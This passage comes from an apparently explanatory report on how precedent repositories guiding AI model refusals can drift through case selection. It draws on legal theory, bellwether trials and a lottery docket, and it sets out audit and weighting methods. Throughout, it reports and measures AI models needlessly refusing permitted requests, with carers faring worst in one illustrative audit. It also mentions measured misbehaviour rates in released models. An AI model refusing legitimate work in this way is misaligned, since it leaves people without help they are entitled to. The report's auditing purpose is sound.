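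Rachlinski compares courts with legislatures and finds neither better overall. Legislatures can consider a whole class of situations and weigh one use of money against another. Courts can see the same question repeatedly and from different sides. If a credit card has a misleadingly low introductory rate, for example, a customer might sue to get money back, or the company might sue to collect a debt. Several courts can try different answers, later judges can adopt the most sensible one, and appeals courts can correct mistakes at some distance from the emotions of a trial.

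*Garcia v. Google*, which Shahshahani discusses, is a good example of such a correction. An actress received death threats after a film-maker dubbed anti-Muslim insults over her brief performance. She asked a court to make YouTube remove the film's trailer, claiming that she owned the copyright in her performance. In 2014 an appeals panel stretched copyright law to help her, but a larger panel of the same court reversed the decision the following year.

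Rachlinski considers the US Supreme Court especially vulnerable to lasting mistakes because it has no court above it and no equal to compare itself with. A single body that decided every dispute under an AI principle, such as Abiri's proposed AI Court, would be in the same position. It would also hear only one side of most questions, since nearly all complaints would come from users whom the assistant had refused.

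Vivid cases can also distort general rules written in advance. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes in Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls. Congress responded with a law on abandoned waste sites that suited Love Canal, where many families lived on the site and the waste came from a single company that could afford to pay. Rachlinski argues that the law worked badly elsewhere, because it applied strict clean-up standards to empty land and made the remaining companies pay when others had gone bankrupt. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous waste disposal sixteenth among the country's environmental problems, while the public ranked chemical waste first. A developer that revised its principle after one notorious conversation could make the same kind of mistake, and later disputes would not automatically trigger a review of the revision.

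### When hard cases make bad law

Judges have said that hard cases make bad law since at least the 1830s. Shahshahani uses a mathematical model to work out when this is true. He separates three meanings of "hard": the case involves a special hardship that the rule cannot take into account, its outcome is especially important, or its facts are close to the line. Only the third resembles what "hard case" has meant so far in this report.

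The court in the model wants a good rule for the future, but it also wants the right result for the people in front of it. It places a line at r, while the best available position is H. Its satisfaction is

−|r − H| + e,

where it receives e, the importance of the case, only if it reaches the result it thinks is right. If the case is at x and the best line would give the wrong result, the court has to move the line to x to help the person. It does so when e is greater than |x − H|.

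In the running example, suppose a nurse makes a request at 66 during an emergency. The best general line is 60, and the rule cannot include an exception for emergencies because anyone could claim to be in one. The panel can allow the request only by moving the line about six points too far. It will do so if helping the nurse is worth more to it than six points of error in the rule. If the request were at 85, helping would have to be worth more than 25 points of error.

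Cases close to the line are therefore more likely to make bad law, though the law they make is less bad. More important cases are also more likely to make bad law. Without special hardship, neither closeness nor importance leads to bad law, because the best rule already gives the right result. To illustrate how large the effect could be, Shahshahani assumes that the best line is in the middle of the scale, that cases are spread evenly across the scale, and that their importance ranges from zero to half the scale's length. On a 100-point scale, about one case in six would then move the line, by an average of 12.5 points.

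These results apply to a single court. When Shahshahani adds a lower court that can slant its account of the facts, some cases produce bad law even when they involve no special hardship.

He also finds that litigators who pick cases to change the law can improve it, even if the rule they want is far from the best one. In a simplified version of the model, each case sets the line at its own position, and the best line is again at 50. If cases arrive at random, the line ends up an average of 25 points from the best one. A litigator who wants the line at 80 and may turn down one case reduces the average error to about 24 points, mainly by rejecting cases at the low end of the scale. If the litigator can turn down any number of cases, they can wait for one at 80, and the error rises to 30 points. An advocacy group with a little influence over a repository's cases may therefore do some good, but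 it could do harm if it controlled which cases were included.

Shahshahani assumes that later judges cannot simply change a bad rule, so his model explains how errors arise but not how long they last. He also assumes that the law cannot mention the hardship. A repository can store the nurse's whole situation, and a capable AI could recognize that the precedent applies only to emergencies. This would remove much of the danger when the assistant can check the important fact, for instance because a hospital has set up the nurse's account. If it has only the user's word, the fact may be of little use even when it is in the record.

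### Which conditions hold for an AI repository

No AI repository has run long enough to show whether it corrects itself, so the legal theories can only suggest what to look for. The first requirement is that users can challenge how the assistant applies a principle, even on questions that a precedent seems to have settled. Feng and colleagues planned to add only queries that have no close precedent. This is a good way to fill gaps but would be a poor way to correct a wrong ruling, because any request that could expose the mistake would closely resemble the wrongly decided case and so would not be added. The same problem would arise with a correct ruling that the public no longer agrees with.

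Someone also has to gain from challenging a refusal, and a single refusal is rarely worth a complaint. If a needless refusal wastes $5 worth of time for each of 10,000 users, and a complaint takes $50 worth of effort, none of them has a financial reason to complain, even though together they lose $50,000. A business that makes 1,000 such requests loses $5,000 and does have a reason, so complaints would probably correct the refusals that affect businesses first. Rubin, like Galanter, would expect the rule to shift in favour of the developer, which faces the same question every day.

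The developer's interests may partly coincide with the public's, since needless refusals drive customers away and harmful answers can lead to lawsuits. The developer may therefore correct some mistakes faster than any deciding body would, but it has less reason to correct mistakes that affect people who bring in little money. Fixing the assistant also leaves the record unchanged unless the developer adds a precedent.

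The last condition is that unserved users leave some trace. In the example of requests that halve every month, the first month's logs would contain 1,000 needless refusals, so a developer that kept those logs could still find the mistake a year later. But people who never try the assistant because friends told them it won't help leave nothing in its logs. They may appear in the logs of a more permissive assistant, if its developer is willing to share them.

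A court normally has to wait for a real dispute, but anyone can type a request that users have stopped making and ask a panel whether the assistant should have answered it. Hadfield's problem is therefore easier to solve for a repository than for a court, but only if the operator looks for the missing requests instead of waiting for complaints.

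## How to measure the shift caused by selection

Selection can have an effect even if every decision in a repository is correct, so evidence of that effect has to come from the disputes that were never included. The basic method is to draw disputes at random, ask a panel of the public to decide them, and count how often the assistant decides them differently.

### The audit in order

1. Define the dispute population. The auditor writes down which assistant, users and months the audit covers, and what counts as a dispute. One possible test is whether at least a tenth of informed people would disagree with the rest.
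2. Draw a random sample in which every dispute has the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone complained about it.
3. Have a representative panel decide each dispute under the principle, without seeing the assistant's answer or the precedents. The auditor keeps the votes as well as the decision.
4. Have the assistant decide the same disputes with the principle and the repository. Models do not always repeat their answers, so the auditor runs each dispute several times and takes the most common decision.
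5. Count the mismatches, meaning disputes that the panel and the assistant decided differently.

Suppose the sample has 400 disputes and the auditor finds 76 mismatches, or 19 per cent. If p is the share of mismatches and n the number of disputes, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 3.8 percentage points here. The rate in the whole population is therefore probably between 15 and 23 per cent. Halving the margin would take 1,600 disputes.

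The definition in the first step strongly affects the result. If only one request in 50 is a possible dispute, a 19 per cent mismatch rate among disputes is about 0.4 per cent of all requests. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, so an audit report has to state its definition next to its result.

Even when an auditor knows where the assistant tends to go wrong, a random sample can be more informative than a collection of known failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the two approaches at OpenAI. They drew past ChatGPT conversations at random, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. They also made predictions from prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models failed on them. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed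 by at least half, the random conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

The random conversations were less reliable for exact rates. The predicted rate at which GPT-5.4 would misuse web search as a calculator was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how its tools worked. An auditor should therefore test the assistant in the same set-up that users have.

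Language models could replace the panel at much lower cost, but the answer would depend heavily on how the auditor combined their judgments. Zhang and colleagues used three judges to check five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In the scenarios that most divided the models, all five failed 9.7 per cent of the time when failure required a majority of the judges, but 49.4 per cent of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

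### Which mistakes, and for whom

The total of 76 doesn't show the direction of the errors. If there were as many wrong refusals as wrong permissions, the assistant would refuse as many disputes as the public would, and comparing refusal rates would not reveal the errors. The auditor should therefore measure wrong refusals as a share of the disputes the public would permit, and wrong permissions as a share of those it would refuse, then do the same for groups of users.

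| | Disputes | Mismatches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel would allow (wrong refusals) | 240 | 61 | 25% |
| Panel would refuse (wrong permissions) | 160 | 15 | 9% |
| Disputes involving carers | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All other disputes | 360 | 60 | 17% |

In this made-up result, the assistant is mainly too cautious. Carers seem to fare worst, but with a margin of error of 15 points for 40 disputes, their rate could be anywhere from 25 to 55 per cent. An auditor interested in a small group should sample more of its disputes and give each less weight in the overall figure. Naming the groups in advance also helps, because among 20 groups one is likely to look unusual by chance.

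### Separating selection from other causes

Not all of the 19 per cent is due to selection. The model may misread the principle, the panel may have gone against the public on a close question, or the repository may be too small. Some of the recorded decisions may also be wrong.

To check for wrong decisions, a panel decides the recorded precedents again, using the original requests instead of the summaries. If the panel disagrees with six of 280 precedents, wrong decisions are rare. A different result on a closely divided case is weak evidence of a mistake.

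The auditor then builds a comparison repository of another 280 disputes, drawn at random from the same population, decided by the panel and recorded in the same format. The same model decides the original 400 disputes with this repository in place of the real one. None of the 400 may appear in it, or the model could look up the answer.

Suppose the comparison repository leads to 24 mismatches, or 6 per cent. Misreadings by the model, unlucky panel votes and the small number of precedents affect both tests, so they cannot easily explain the difference. If wrong decisions are rare, about 13 of the 19 points come from selection.

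The margin of error for those 13 points depends on how many disputes had different results in the two tests. If 60 were mismatches only with the real repository, 8 only with the comparison and 16 with both, the margin is again 3.8 points. It doesn't include the chance variation from drawing one particular set of 280 cases. An auditor with a larger pool of decided disputes can draw several comparison repositories from it and average the results.

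If wrong decisions are common, the auditor can run a third test to separate their effect from the effect of selection. In this test, the auditor keeps the real repository's cases but replaces each wrong decision with the panel's.

| Repository given to the assistant | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Real cases, decisions as recorded | 19% |
| Real cases, wrong decisions corrected | 15% |
| Random cases, decided by the panel | 6% |

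With these results, wrong decisions would account for 4 points and selection for 9. A fourth test, with the written principle and no precedents, would show whether the repository helps at all. If the assistant's mismatch rate were only 11 per cent without the repository, the operator would do better to switch the repository off until someone had repaired it.

The difference can also be negative, because a repository rich in close cases may guide the assistant better than a random one of the same size. Selection would then help this assistant.

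### Inverse-probability weighting

The two samples and the second review of the precedents require 960 panel decisions. An auditor who cannot obtain that many may be able to correct the existing record statistically, provided the auditor knows how likely each kind of dispute was to enter it.

Suppose 5 per cent of 100,000 disputes are hard cases. A hard case has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a precedent, and any other dispute has a 0.1 per cent chance. The repository will have about 500 hard cases and 95 others, so hard cases will make up 84 per cent of it.

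Inverse-probability weighting gives each precedent a weight of 1/s(x), where s(x) is the chance that a dispute of its type enters the record. Each hard case gets a weight of 10 and each other case a weight of 1,000, so the 500 hard cases count as 5,000 disputes and the 95 others as 95,000, which restores the original proportions. A dispute with a one in 1,000 chance of entry counts 1,000 times if it enters, so on average it counts once.

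The same weights correct any average taken over the record. If y is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an allowed request, and w is the weight, the estimated share of refusals among all disputes is

Σwy / Σw.

If half of the hard cases and a fifth of the others are refusals, refusals make up 45 per cent of the repository. The weighted estimate is 21.5 per cent, which is the correct figure for the population.

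To estimate mismatches this way, the auditor hides one precedent at a time, along with any near copies, and has the assistant decide that case using the rest. The auditor then divides the total weight of the cases the assistant gets wrong by the total weight of all the cases. The result estimates the mismatch rate across all disputes without a new sample.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. A standard measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 105 here, so the 595 precedents are only about as informative as 105 disputes drawn at random. This is because the estimate depends almost entirely on the 95 ordinary cases. The margin of error for the 21.5 per cent estimate is about 8 percentage points.

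### When the weights are wrong

The auditor rarely knows s(x) exactly. If cases enter the repository because raters disagreed about them, the auditor can estimate s(x) from the stored ratings. If cases enter through complaints, the auditor would have to know how likely people are to complain, which may depend on facts that nobody recorded.

Researchers in other fields face a similar problem, which they call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial, so the data depend on judges' earlier decisions. Similarly, nobody knows how a panel would have decided a dispute that the deciding body turned away.

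Weighting may not correct for selection if the auditor overlooks one of its causes. In a simulation of heart patients in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), two factors determined which patients were tested, and a model trained on the tested patients tended to rank higher-risk people below lower-risk people. Weights based on only one factor made no difference, while weights based on both corrected the direction of the ranking, although it was still far from perfect.

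*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of how cases were selected can correct some of the resulting error. The paper examined whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Looking only at problems the model had solved made its reasoning seem faithful about 7 percentage points more often than it was. Estimating each problem's chance of being solved from its number of steps, then weighting the results accordingly, removed 23 to 34 per cent of this error, depending on the estimation method. The rest probably remained because the number of steps captures only part of what makes a problem hard. Extreme weights were not the cause, since none was above 4.

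In such a case, an auditor could easily mistake the corrected figure for the true one. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026), a guide for genetics researchers, warns that weighting can give a "false sense of bias removal" because it changes the numbers even when it misses the main cause of selection.

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of dispute that had no chance of entering the repository, because there are no such precedents to weight and 1/s(x) would require dividing by zero. For example, if people harmed by an answer never see it and so never complain, their disputes are missing from the record. Suppose such disputes make up 10 per cent of the population and the assistant gets half of them wrong. They add 5 percentage points to the true mismatch rate, but the auditor cannot detect this from the weighted record and has to find such disputes elsewhere.

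### What research on active learning adds

Machine-learning researchers often select cases on purpose. In active learning, a program picks the examples that seem most informative and asks people to label only those, which saves labour but makes the labelled set unrepresentative. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out how to correct for this when the program draws cases one at a time and never draws the same one twice. If the pool has N cases, the program labels M of them, and the case drawn at step m had a chance q of being drawn at that step, its weight is

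1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If every remaining case is equally likely to be drawn, the weight is 1. In a pool of 10,000 from which the program will label 400, the first case drawn gets a weight of about 0.14 if it was ten times as likely as average to be drawn, and about 9.6 if it was a tenth as likely. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted average is unbiased as long as every case has some chance of selection. Of 15 much-cited papers they checked, two mentioned the bias that selection causes and none corrected it.

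Weights that improve an audit do not necessarily improve training. They helped when Farquhar and colleagues fitted straight lines to data, but neural networks trained to recognise images did no better with them and often did slightly worse. A flexible network tends to fit its training examples too closely, and a surplus of difficult examples partly offsets this. An operator who trains a model on a repository should therefore test whether weighting the precedents helps before adopting it.

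Active selection can also reduce the number of disputes the panel has to decide. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a smaller model to predict where a larger one would do badly, tested more of those cases and weighted the results. On text-classification tasks, the error in their estimates was typically 25 to 50 per cent lower than with the same number of random cases. The method did poorly on one set of film reviews with many wrong labels, so it may also do poorly in audits where the panel's own decisions are uncertain.

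In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that weighting each question separately no longer beat random sampling when models wrote out full answers. A question that the smaller model is confident about but the larger one gets wrong is unlikely to be drawn, and has a very large weight when it is. They instead sorted questions into five groups by how much the smaller model's answers varied in meaning, and drew at random within each group, so that all the questions in a group had the same weight. This saved about 23 per cent of the labels on average.

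For a repository audit, grouping is the safer choice. Suppose the auditor can identify a fifth of disputes as probably hard, and the assistant errs on 50 per cent of those and 11 per cent of the rest. The best division of 400 panel decisions is about 113 for the hard group and 287 for the other, compared with 80 and 320 in a simple random sample. This division reduces the margin of error from 3.8 to 3.5 percentage points. Alternatively, the auditor could keep the 3.8-point margin and ask the panel to decide only about 325 disputes.

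### Figures that do not measure the shift

Operators usually have statistics that are easier to collect, such as the share of challenged decisions that the deciding body overturns. That share also depends on who appeals, so Appeals Centre Europe's rate of 59 per cent is compatible with very different error rates across all of the platforms' decisions.

An even split between wins for users and wins for the developer is not reliable evidence of balance. Gelbach proves in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* that Shavell's result, under which any win rate is possible among decided cases, holds even if both sides are equally well informed and their predictions are almost perfectly accurate. Accurate predictions lead to settlements, so the decided cases are the few in which somebody was mistaken. If both sides correctly predict that users would win 90 of 100 disputes,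 they settle those 90. If users then win two of the remaining ten, the recorded win rate is 20 per cent, although users would have won 92 per cent of all the disputes.

Changes in the win rate are not much safer to rely on. Gelbach describes how plaintiffs can win a smaller share of trials after the law moves in their favour. His argument can be illustrated with the same assumptions as the earlier example of a better-informed defendant, where damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and the plaintiff makes a single demand.

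| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes with a 20% chance for the plaintiff | 4 | 1 |
| Disputes with a 50% chance | 4 | 7 |
| Disputes with an 80% chance | 4 | 4 |
| Average chance over all 12 disputes | 50% | 57.5% |
| Plaintiff's best demand | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Disputes that go to trial | 20% and 50% | 20% only |
| Plaintiffs' win rate at trial | 35% | 20% |

The new rule makes cases of middling strength so common that the plaintiff does better by lowering the demand and settling them. Only the weakest cases still go to trial, so the plaintiff's win rate falls.

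Klerman and Lee, who defend the use of win rates, rule out such reversals by making assumptions about how disputes are distributed. In the model descended from Priest and Klein's, their assumption holds if the strength of disputes follows a normal curve. Gelbach points out that it fails for Student's t with 50 degrees of freedom, which looks almost identical. Nobody can check which curve is right, because the strength of a dispute can't be observed on a numerical scale. So if an operator rewrites a principle in users' favour, the share of complaints that users win can't be relied on to show whether the change worked.

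Agreement among raters is just as uninformative if the auditor measures it only on recorded cases. Suppose five people rate each dispute and the operator records only the disputes with at least two raters on each side. Every recorded case has a three-to-two split, so two raters picked at random will agree 40 per cent of the time, even if the public agrees on everything else. If the operator instead records only disputes with at most one dissenter, agreement will be at least 60 per cent, however divided the public is.

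An assistant's success on recorded cases can be misleading for the same reason. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) describes models that do well on the kinds of material selected for their training data but fail on chemistries that were not selected.

### Finding disputes that nobody raised

The second step of the audit is the hardest because there is no list of unraised disputes to sample from. Usage logs are the best starting point because a random draw from them gives every logged request a known chance of selection.

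The auditor then has to pick out the disputes. Suppose an auditor draws 20,000 requests and a language model flags 1,000 as possible disputes. Human raters confirm 800 of these. They also check a random 500 of the 19,000 requests the model did not flag and find four disputes. Each of the four represents 38 requests, which implies that the model missed about 152 disputes, or 16 per cent of all disputes. Without the second check, the audit would leave these out. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases, but it shows whether the gap is large enough to justify more work.

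A random sample can still miss uncommon problems. A type that makes up 0.75 per cent of disputes has a 5 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 400. OpenAI considers replayed conversations better for finding the range of problems likely in normal use, and purpose-built tests better for finding rare but severe ones.

Logs also leave out whole groups of users and conversations. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Their sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests that reach the model through other companies' software. People may well choose temporary chats for the sensitive questions on which a principle is most disputed. The exclusions were made for privacy or technical reasons, but an audit based on such logs covers only the remaining traffic.

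Refusals change what enters the logs later. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations in which the same model refused one of two nearly identical requests and answered the other. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in that conversation. The other models showed no clear effect. When a user stops after a refusal, the auditor loses the follow-up in which the user might have explained, for example, that the medicine was for a parent. In one set of conversations, some users kept retrying refused requests, so the auditor may also need to group repeated attempts to avoid counting one dispute several times.

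Summaries of logs are a poor substitute for the logs. Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude, groups similar conversations and reports on the groups. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), it protects privacy by leaving out small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A dispute that came up in 40 conversations could therefore be missing from the report. An auditor who needs such cases would have to sample individual conversations, perhaps inside the developer's systems and with personal details removed.

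Outside auditors may have no access to a developer's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public alternative, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had recent OpenAI models reply to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private data. The public estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for problems involving longer tasks and tool use, which are rare in WildChat. These estimates are accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to measure a 13-point shift.

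Other collections may have no known relation to the population. The 317 conversations in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) came from a commercial database that mostly covers travel, and there is no record of how likely each conversation was to be included. Such a set can provide examples of disputes, but the auditor cannot weight them or use them to estimate how common anything is.

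For disputes that appear in no log, the auditor has to rely on test requests, written for example with carers or with organisations that help stalking victims. Nobody knows how many real disputes each test request represents, so the auditor should report these results separately from the 19 per cent. If the assistant wrongly refused 18 of 30 requests written with carers, the operator would know that the repository fails carers, but not how many.

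## How to choose cases so that the record stays close to the public's reading

When an audit finds that a repository has moved an assistant away from the public's reading, adding more cases from the same sources may only repeat the problem. The operator has to change how disputes reach the record. Each of the several ways to do this corrects a different fault.

| Design | What it fixes | Main cost | How it fails | Experience so far |
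|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw disputes by lot | Favouritism in the choice | Time spent on easy disputes | Rare kinds may not come up | Some test trials in mass litigation |
| Draw a set number from each kind | Missing rare kinds | Sorting the disputes first | The sorters overlook a kind | At least one mass litigation |
| Have opposing sides divide the pool and pick | One-sided picks | Finding two well-informed opponents | The sides rank disputes differently | Proofs and simulations |
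| Fill the gap around the decision line | A misplaced line | Finding or writing cases in between | An early wrong ruling misdirects the search | OpenAI picks examples near boundaries, but also supplies the answers |
| Separate choosers from deciders | Deciders who steer the docket | A second body | The choosers have aims of their own | Mass litigation, where the parties often choose |
| Publish declined cases with reasons | Gaps that nobody sees | Staff time | The reasons become a formula | Occasional dissents at the US Supreme Court |
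| Let outsiders force a case onto the docket | Neglected problems | Less control over the workload | Overload, or strategic picks | The US Supreme Court until 1988 |

### A lottery for ordinary cases

In *The Lottery Docket*, Epps and Ortman (2018) propose adding randomly selected cases to the US Supreme Court's docket. The justices would still choose cases, but each year they would also have to decide perhaps 20 to 40 picked by lottery from the final judgments of the federal appeals courts. These rulings would count as precedents. The Court has not adopted the idea.

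Epps and Ortman expect the justices to learn from lottery cases. The justices now mostly see questions that have divided the lower courts, so they know little about how their rules work in routine disputes over evidence or damages. Many lottery cases would matter only to the parties, but together they would give the justices a better idea of the disputes their rules govern.

Appeals judges know that the Supreme Court almost never reviews a routine decision, so the lottery might also make them more careful. Judges have told researchers that they don't much mind being reversed on a close question. Epps and Ortman suspect that being reversed for carelessness in an easy case would be more embarrassing, though they call this a hypothesis. Marin Levy, who reviewed the proposal for the online journal Jotwell in 2018, asked whether even 40 cases would make much difference. The appeals courts now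 issue about 24,000 final decisions a year, so each would have roughly a 1 in 600 chance of review, though Epps and Ortman consider even a small chance better than none.

Their third argument is that the Court overlooks important questions on which the lower courts agree. For decades, appeals courts held that the federal mail fraud law protected the public's right to honest service from officials. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 1987. Congress then passed a new law, and in 2010 the Court read it more narrowly than any appeals court had. Appeals courts often follow one another, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right.

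A lottery would find such questions slowly. If a question comes up in one appeal in 1,000, a lottery of 40 cases a year needs about 17 years to have an even chance of drawing it. The argument for a lottery is stronger for common questions that the Court ignores because they look settled. It is also stronger where skilled advocates influence which cases are chosen, because they cannot influence a random draw. Expert Supreme Court lawyers brought 5.8 per cent of the cases that the Court chose in its 1980 term and more than half by the late 2000s.

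Epps and Ortman answer four objections:

- **A lottery may be unconstitutional.** American judges may not decide who wins by tossing a coin. But courts already assign cases to judges at random, and choosing a case for review does not decide who wins it.
- **It may seem unfair.** Most people who lose an appeal have no realistic chance of Supreme Court review, however bad the mistake. A lottery would give them a small one.
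- **It would take up scarce time.** The Court decided about 150 cases a year for much of the period from the 1960s to the late 1980s, and accepted an average of 81 a year between the 2005 and 2014 terms. Epps and Ortman infer that it has room for a few dozen more.
- **Some questions would arrive too early.** The justices may decide better after several lower courts have examined a question. Epps and Ortman accept this risk, but point out that people suffer under wrong rules while the Court waits. The justices could also give a narrow ruling.

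The reply about time is the least certain, because the justices may decide cases better when they hear fewer. Epps and Ortman also worry that the justices would approve the lower courts' decisions in lottery cases without reviewing them properly. A panel that finds routine AI disputes dull might do the same.

The lottery proposal leaves open whether every judgment should enter the lottery or only those where the losing party requests it. For a repository, automatic entry is better, because a lottery among complaints would leave out everyone who never complained.

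### What pure chance costs

If 5 per cent of disputes are hard cases, 20 random draws contain one on average. The chance that they contain none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 40 draws it is still 13 per cent. The operator needs 59 draws for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hard case.

A single hard case also falls on only one side of the decision line. If the public would allow half of the hard cases and refuse the other half, 20 draws have only a 15 per cent chance of including at least one of each kind.

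The choice of cases matters more when there are more lines to locate. The running example has only one line, and 20 random cases would put a nearest-neighbour reader's line within about 2.4 points of the right place on average. But medical questions, legal questions and questions about other people may each need their own line. With ten such topics, 20 random cases would include about two per topic. When a topic has two cases, both will have the same answer about half the time, which leaves the reader with no line for that topic.

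### Drawing from each kind of dispute

Stratified sampling avoids most of this problem. The operator sorts disputes into kinds, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each. If 400 of 8,000 disputes are hard, the operator can guarantee both sorts of case by drawing ten from the hard ones and ten from the other 7,600. Each dispute's chance of selection is then known, at one in 40 for the hard disputes and one in 760 for the rest, so an auditor can later reweight the record.

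The sorting takes work and is never perfect. If the sorters overlook half of the hard disputes, 200 hard disputes end up among the 7,800 that look ordinary. Ten draws from that group have only about a 23 per cent chance of including at least one, but a docket made up only of disputes that look hard would include none of the 200.

Epps and Ortman consider a similar refinement, a weighted lottery that would make the Supreme Court's random cases resemble the work of the trial courts. In the year to June 2016, claims over injuries and other civil wrongs were 21.6 per cent of new civil cases in the federal trial courts but only 6.0 per cent of new civil appeals. Prisoners' cases were 24.4 per cent of the new cases and 48.8 per cent of the appeals. To restore the trial courts' proportions, the lottery would have to give an injury appeal about seven times the chance of selection that it gives a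 prisoner's appeal.

The choice of categories can change who benefits. Property crime was slightly under-represented among criminal appeals, but health-care fraud, a type of property crime, was slightly over-represented. A health-care fraud case would therefore get a higher or lower weight depending on how finely the administrator divides the cases. Epps and Ortman warn that this gives the administrator political power. The operator of a repository should publish its categories before drawing any cases, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a particular dispute.

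### What mass litigation has learned about test cases

American judges already choose a few cases to stand for thousands. When many people sue over the same drug or device, the federal courts can bring their lawsuits together before one judge, a process called multidistrict litigation. The judge may then hold a few "bellwether" trials. The verdicts do not bind the other plaintiffs, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

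*Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs* (Helland and Yun, 2025) examines how judges choose these cases. A guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, recommends random selection. Yet only 27 per cent of the litigations in the sample used any random element, while in more than half both plaintiffs and defendants picked cases. Some judges combined methods. In the litigation over the blood thinner Xarelto, each side chose ten cases and the judge chose 20, and four were then drawn at random for trial.

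Parties have good reason to pick their most favourable cases instead of typical ones. *Lessons from GM Bellwether Selection*, an article from the law firm Troutman, reports that Judge Furman told the parties in the General Motors litigation to pick representative cases but admitted that the court "cannot police this request".

There is a little evidence on how far such picks differ from a random sample. The consulting firm Analysis Group describes a comparison of the two methods in litigation over the painkillers Bextra and Celebrex. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the plaintiffs' picks in that comparison differed significantly from what random selection would have produced. One litigation is not enough to show whether plaintiffs generally pick less typical cases than defendants.

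Even a random draw can produce an unrepresentative set of trials, because defendants can settle the cases they expect to lose and plaintiffs can drop their weak ones. In litigation over Zimmer knee implants, where both sides had nominated cases, the plaintiffs withdrew 15 of the 16 chosen for trial.

The same thing could happen to a repository's lottery. Suppose it draws 20 complaints, and each side would win ten. If the developer concedes eight of the ten it would lose, the record will show two wins for users and ten for the developer. The remedy, as in the German procedure, is to rule on every drawn dispute, even after a concession. If a ruling is impossible, the operator should record why. A guide that Helland and Yun quote calls withdrawn bellwether cases "important data points", since the reasons for withdrawing them may also apply to other claims.

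It is unclear whether random selection helps end litigation. In Helland and Yun's yearly data, random selection was associated with more resolved cases across all kinds of litigation, but the association was not statistically significant for personal injury alone. In one analysis of their data on individual personal-injury cases, it was associated with a lower monthly chance of settlement. They conclude that selection method does not explain why bellwether trials promote settlement. Settlement rates are a poor test of representativeness, because a shocking verdict in an unusual case can also frighten the parties into settling.

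The Medtronic defibrillator litigation used a method close to stratified sampling. Each side defined up to six categories and assigned every plaintiff to one, and the court drew cases at random from the categories. The two sides then struck cases until three remained. Three cases cannot represent six categories, and the strikes gave the parties back some control over which cases were chosen.

### Letting opposing sides shape the sample

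Cohen and colleagues propose a way to use the parties' knowledge without letting either side dominate. It resembles sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose.

For example, a repository has 25 disputes over refusals and room for five. The 25 disputes have risk scores from 2 to 98, in steps of 4. A users' group wants low-risk requests included, because refusing those looks unreasonable, while the developer wants high-risk ones.

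1. The users' group puts the disputes into one set of three and four sets of five, leaving two out.
2. The developer picks one dispute from each set.

The users' group knows that the developer will pick the riskiest dispute in every set. Its best response is to put the three least risky disputes in the small set, the next five in another set, and so on, leaving out the two riskiest. The developer then picks the disputes at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If the developer makes the sets and the users' group picks, they end up with the same five disputes.

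The general procedure chooses k cases from a pool of n, where n = (2m + 1)k. It divides the pool into one set of m + 1 cases and k − 1 sets of 2m + 1 cases, leaving out m cases. At any point on the scale, the share of chosen cases up to that point differs from the pool's share by at most m/n. In the example, m is 2 and the largest difference is 8 percentage points.

Cohen and colleagues prove that no other sample of the same size has a smaller maximum difference, average difference, or average squared difference. In a simulation, 12 cases chosen this way from a pool of 972 represented the pool about as well as 259 cases chosen at random.

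The proof applies only when both sides know how the disputes rank and want opposite ends of the ranking. Many AI disputes will not meet that condition. For instance, a developer and a users' group might both prefer to avoid an embarrassing topic, and neither would put it forward. The procedure also preserves any bias in the pool. If carers have stopped complaining, their disputes will be missing from even the best possible sample of complaints.

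A sample that represents the pool may still locate the line badly. Given cases at 50 and 70, a nearest-neighbour reader puts the line at 60, which is correct here, but would also put it there if the public's line were at 52 or 68. Cohen and colleagues show that the designer can select cases at any ranks by changing the set sizes. For example, if the users' group names one set of 15 disputes and another of 16, which may overlap, and the developer picks one from each, they will end up with the requests at 58 and 62. But the operator already needs a rough idea of where the line is to choose those set sizes.

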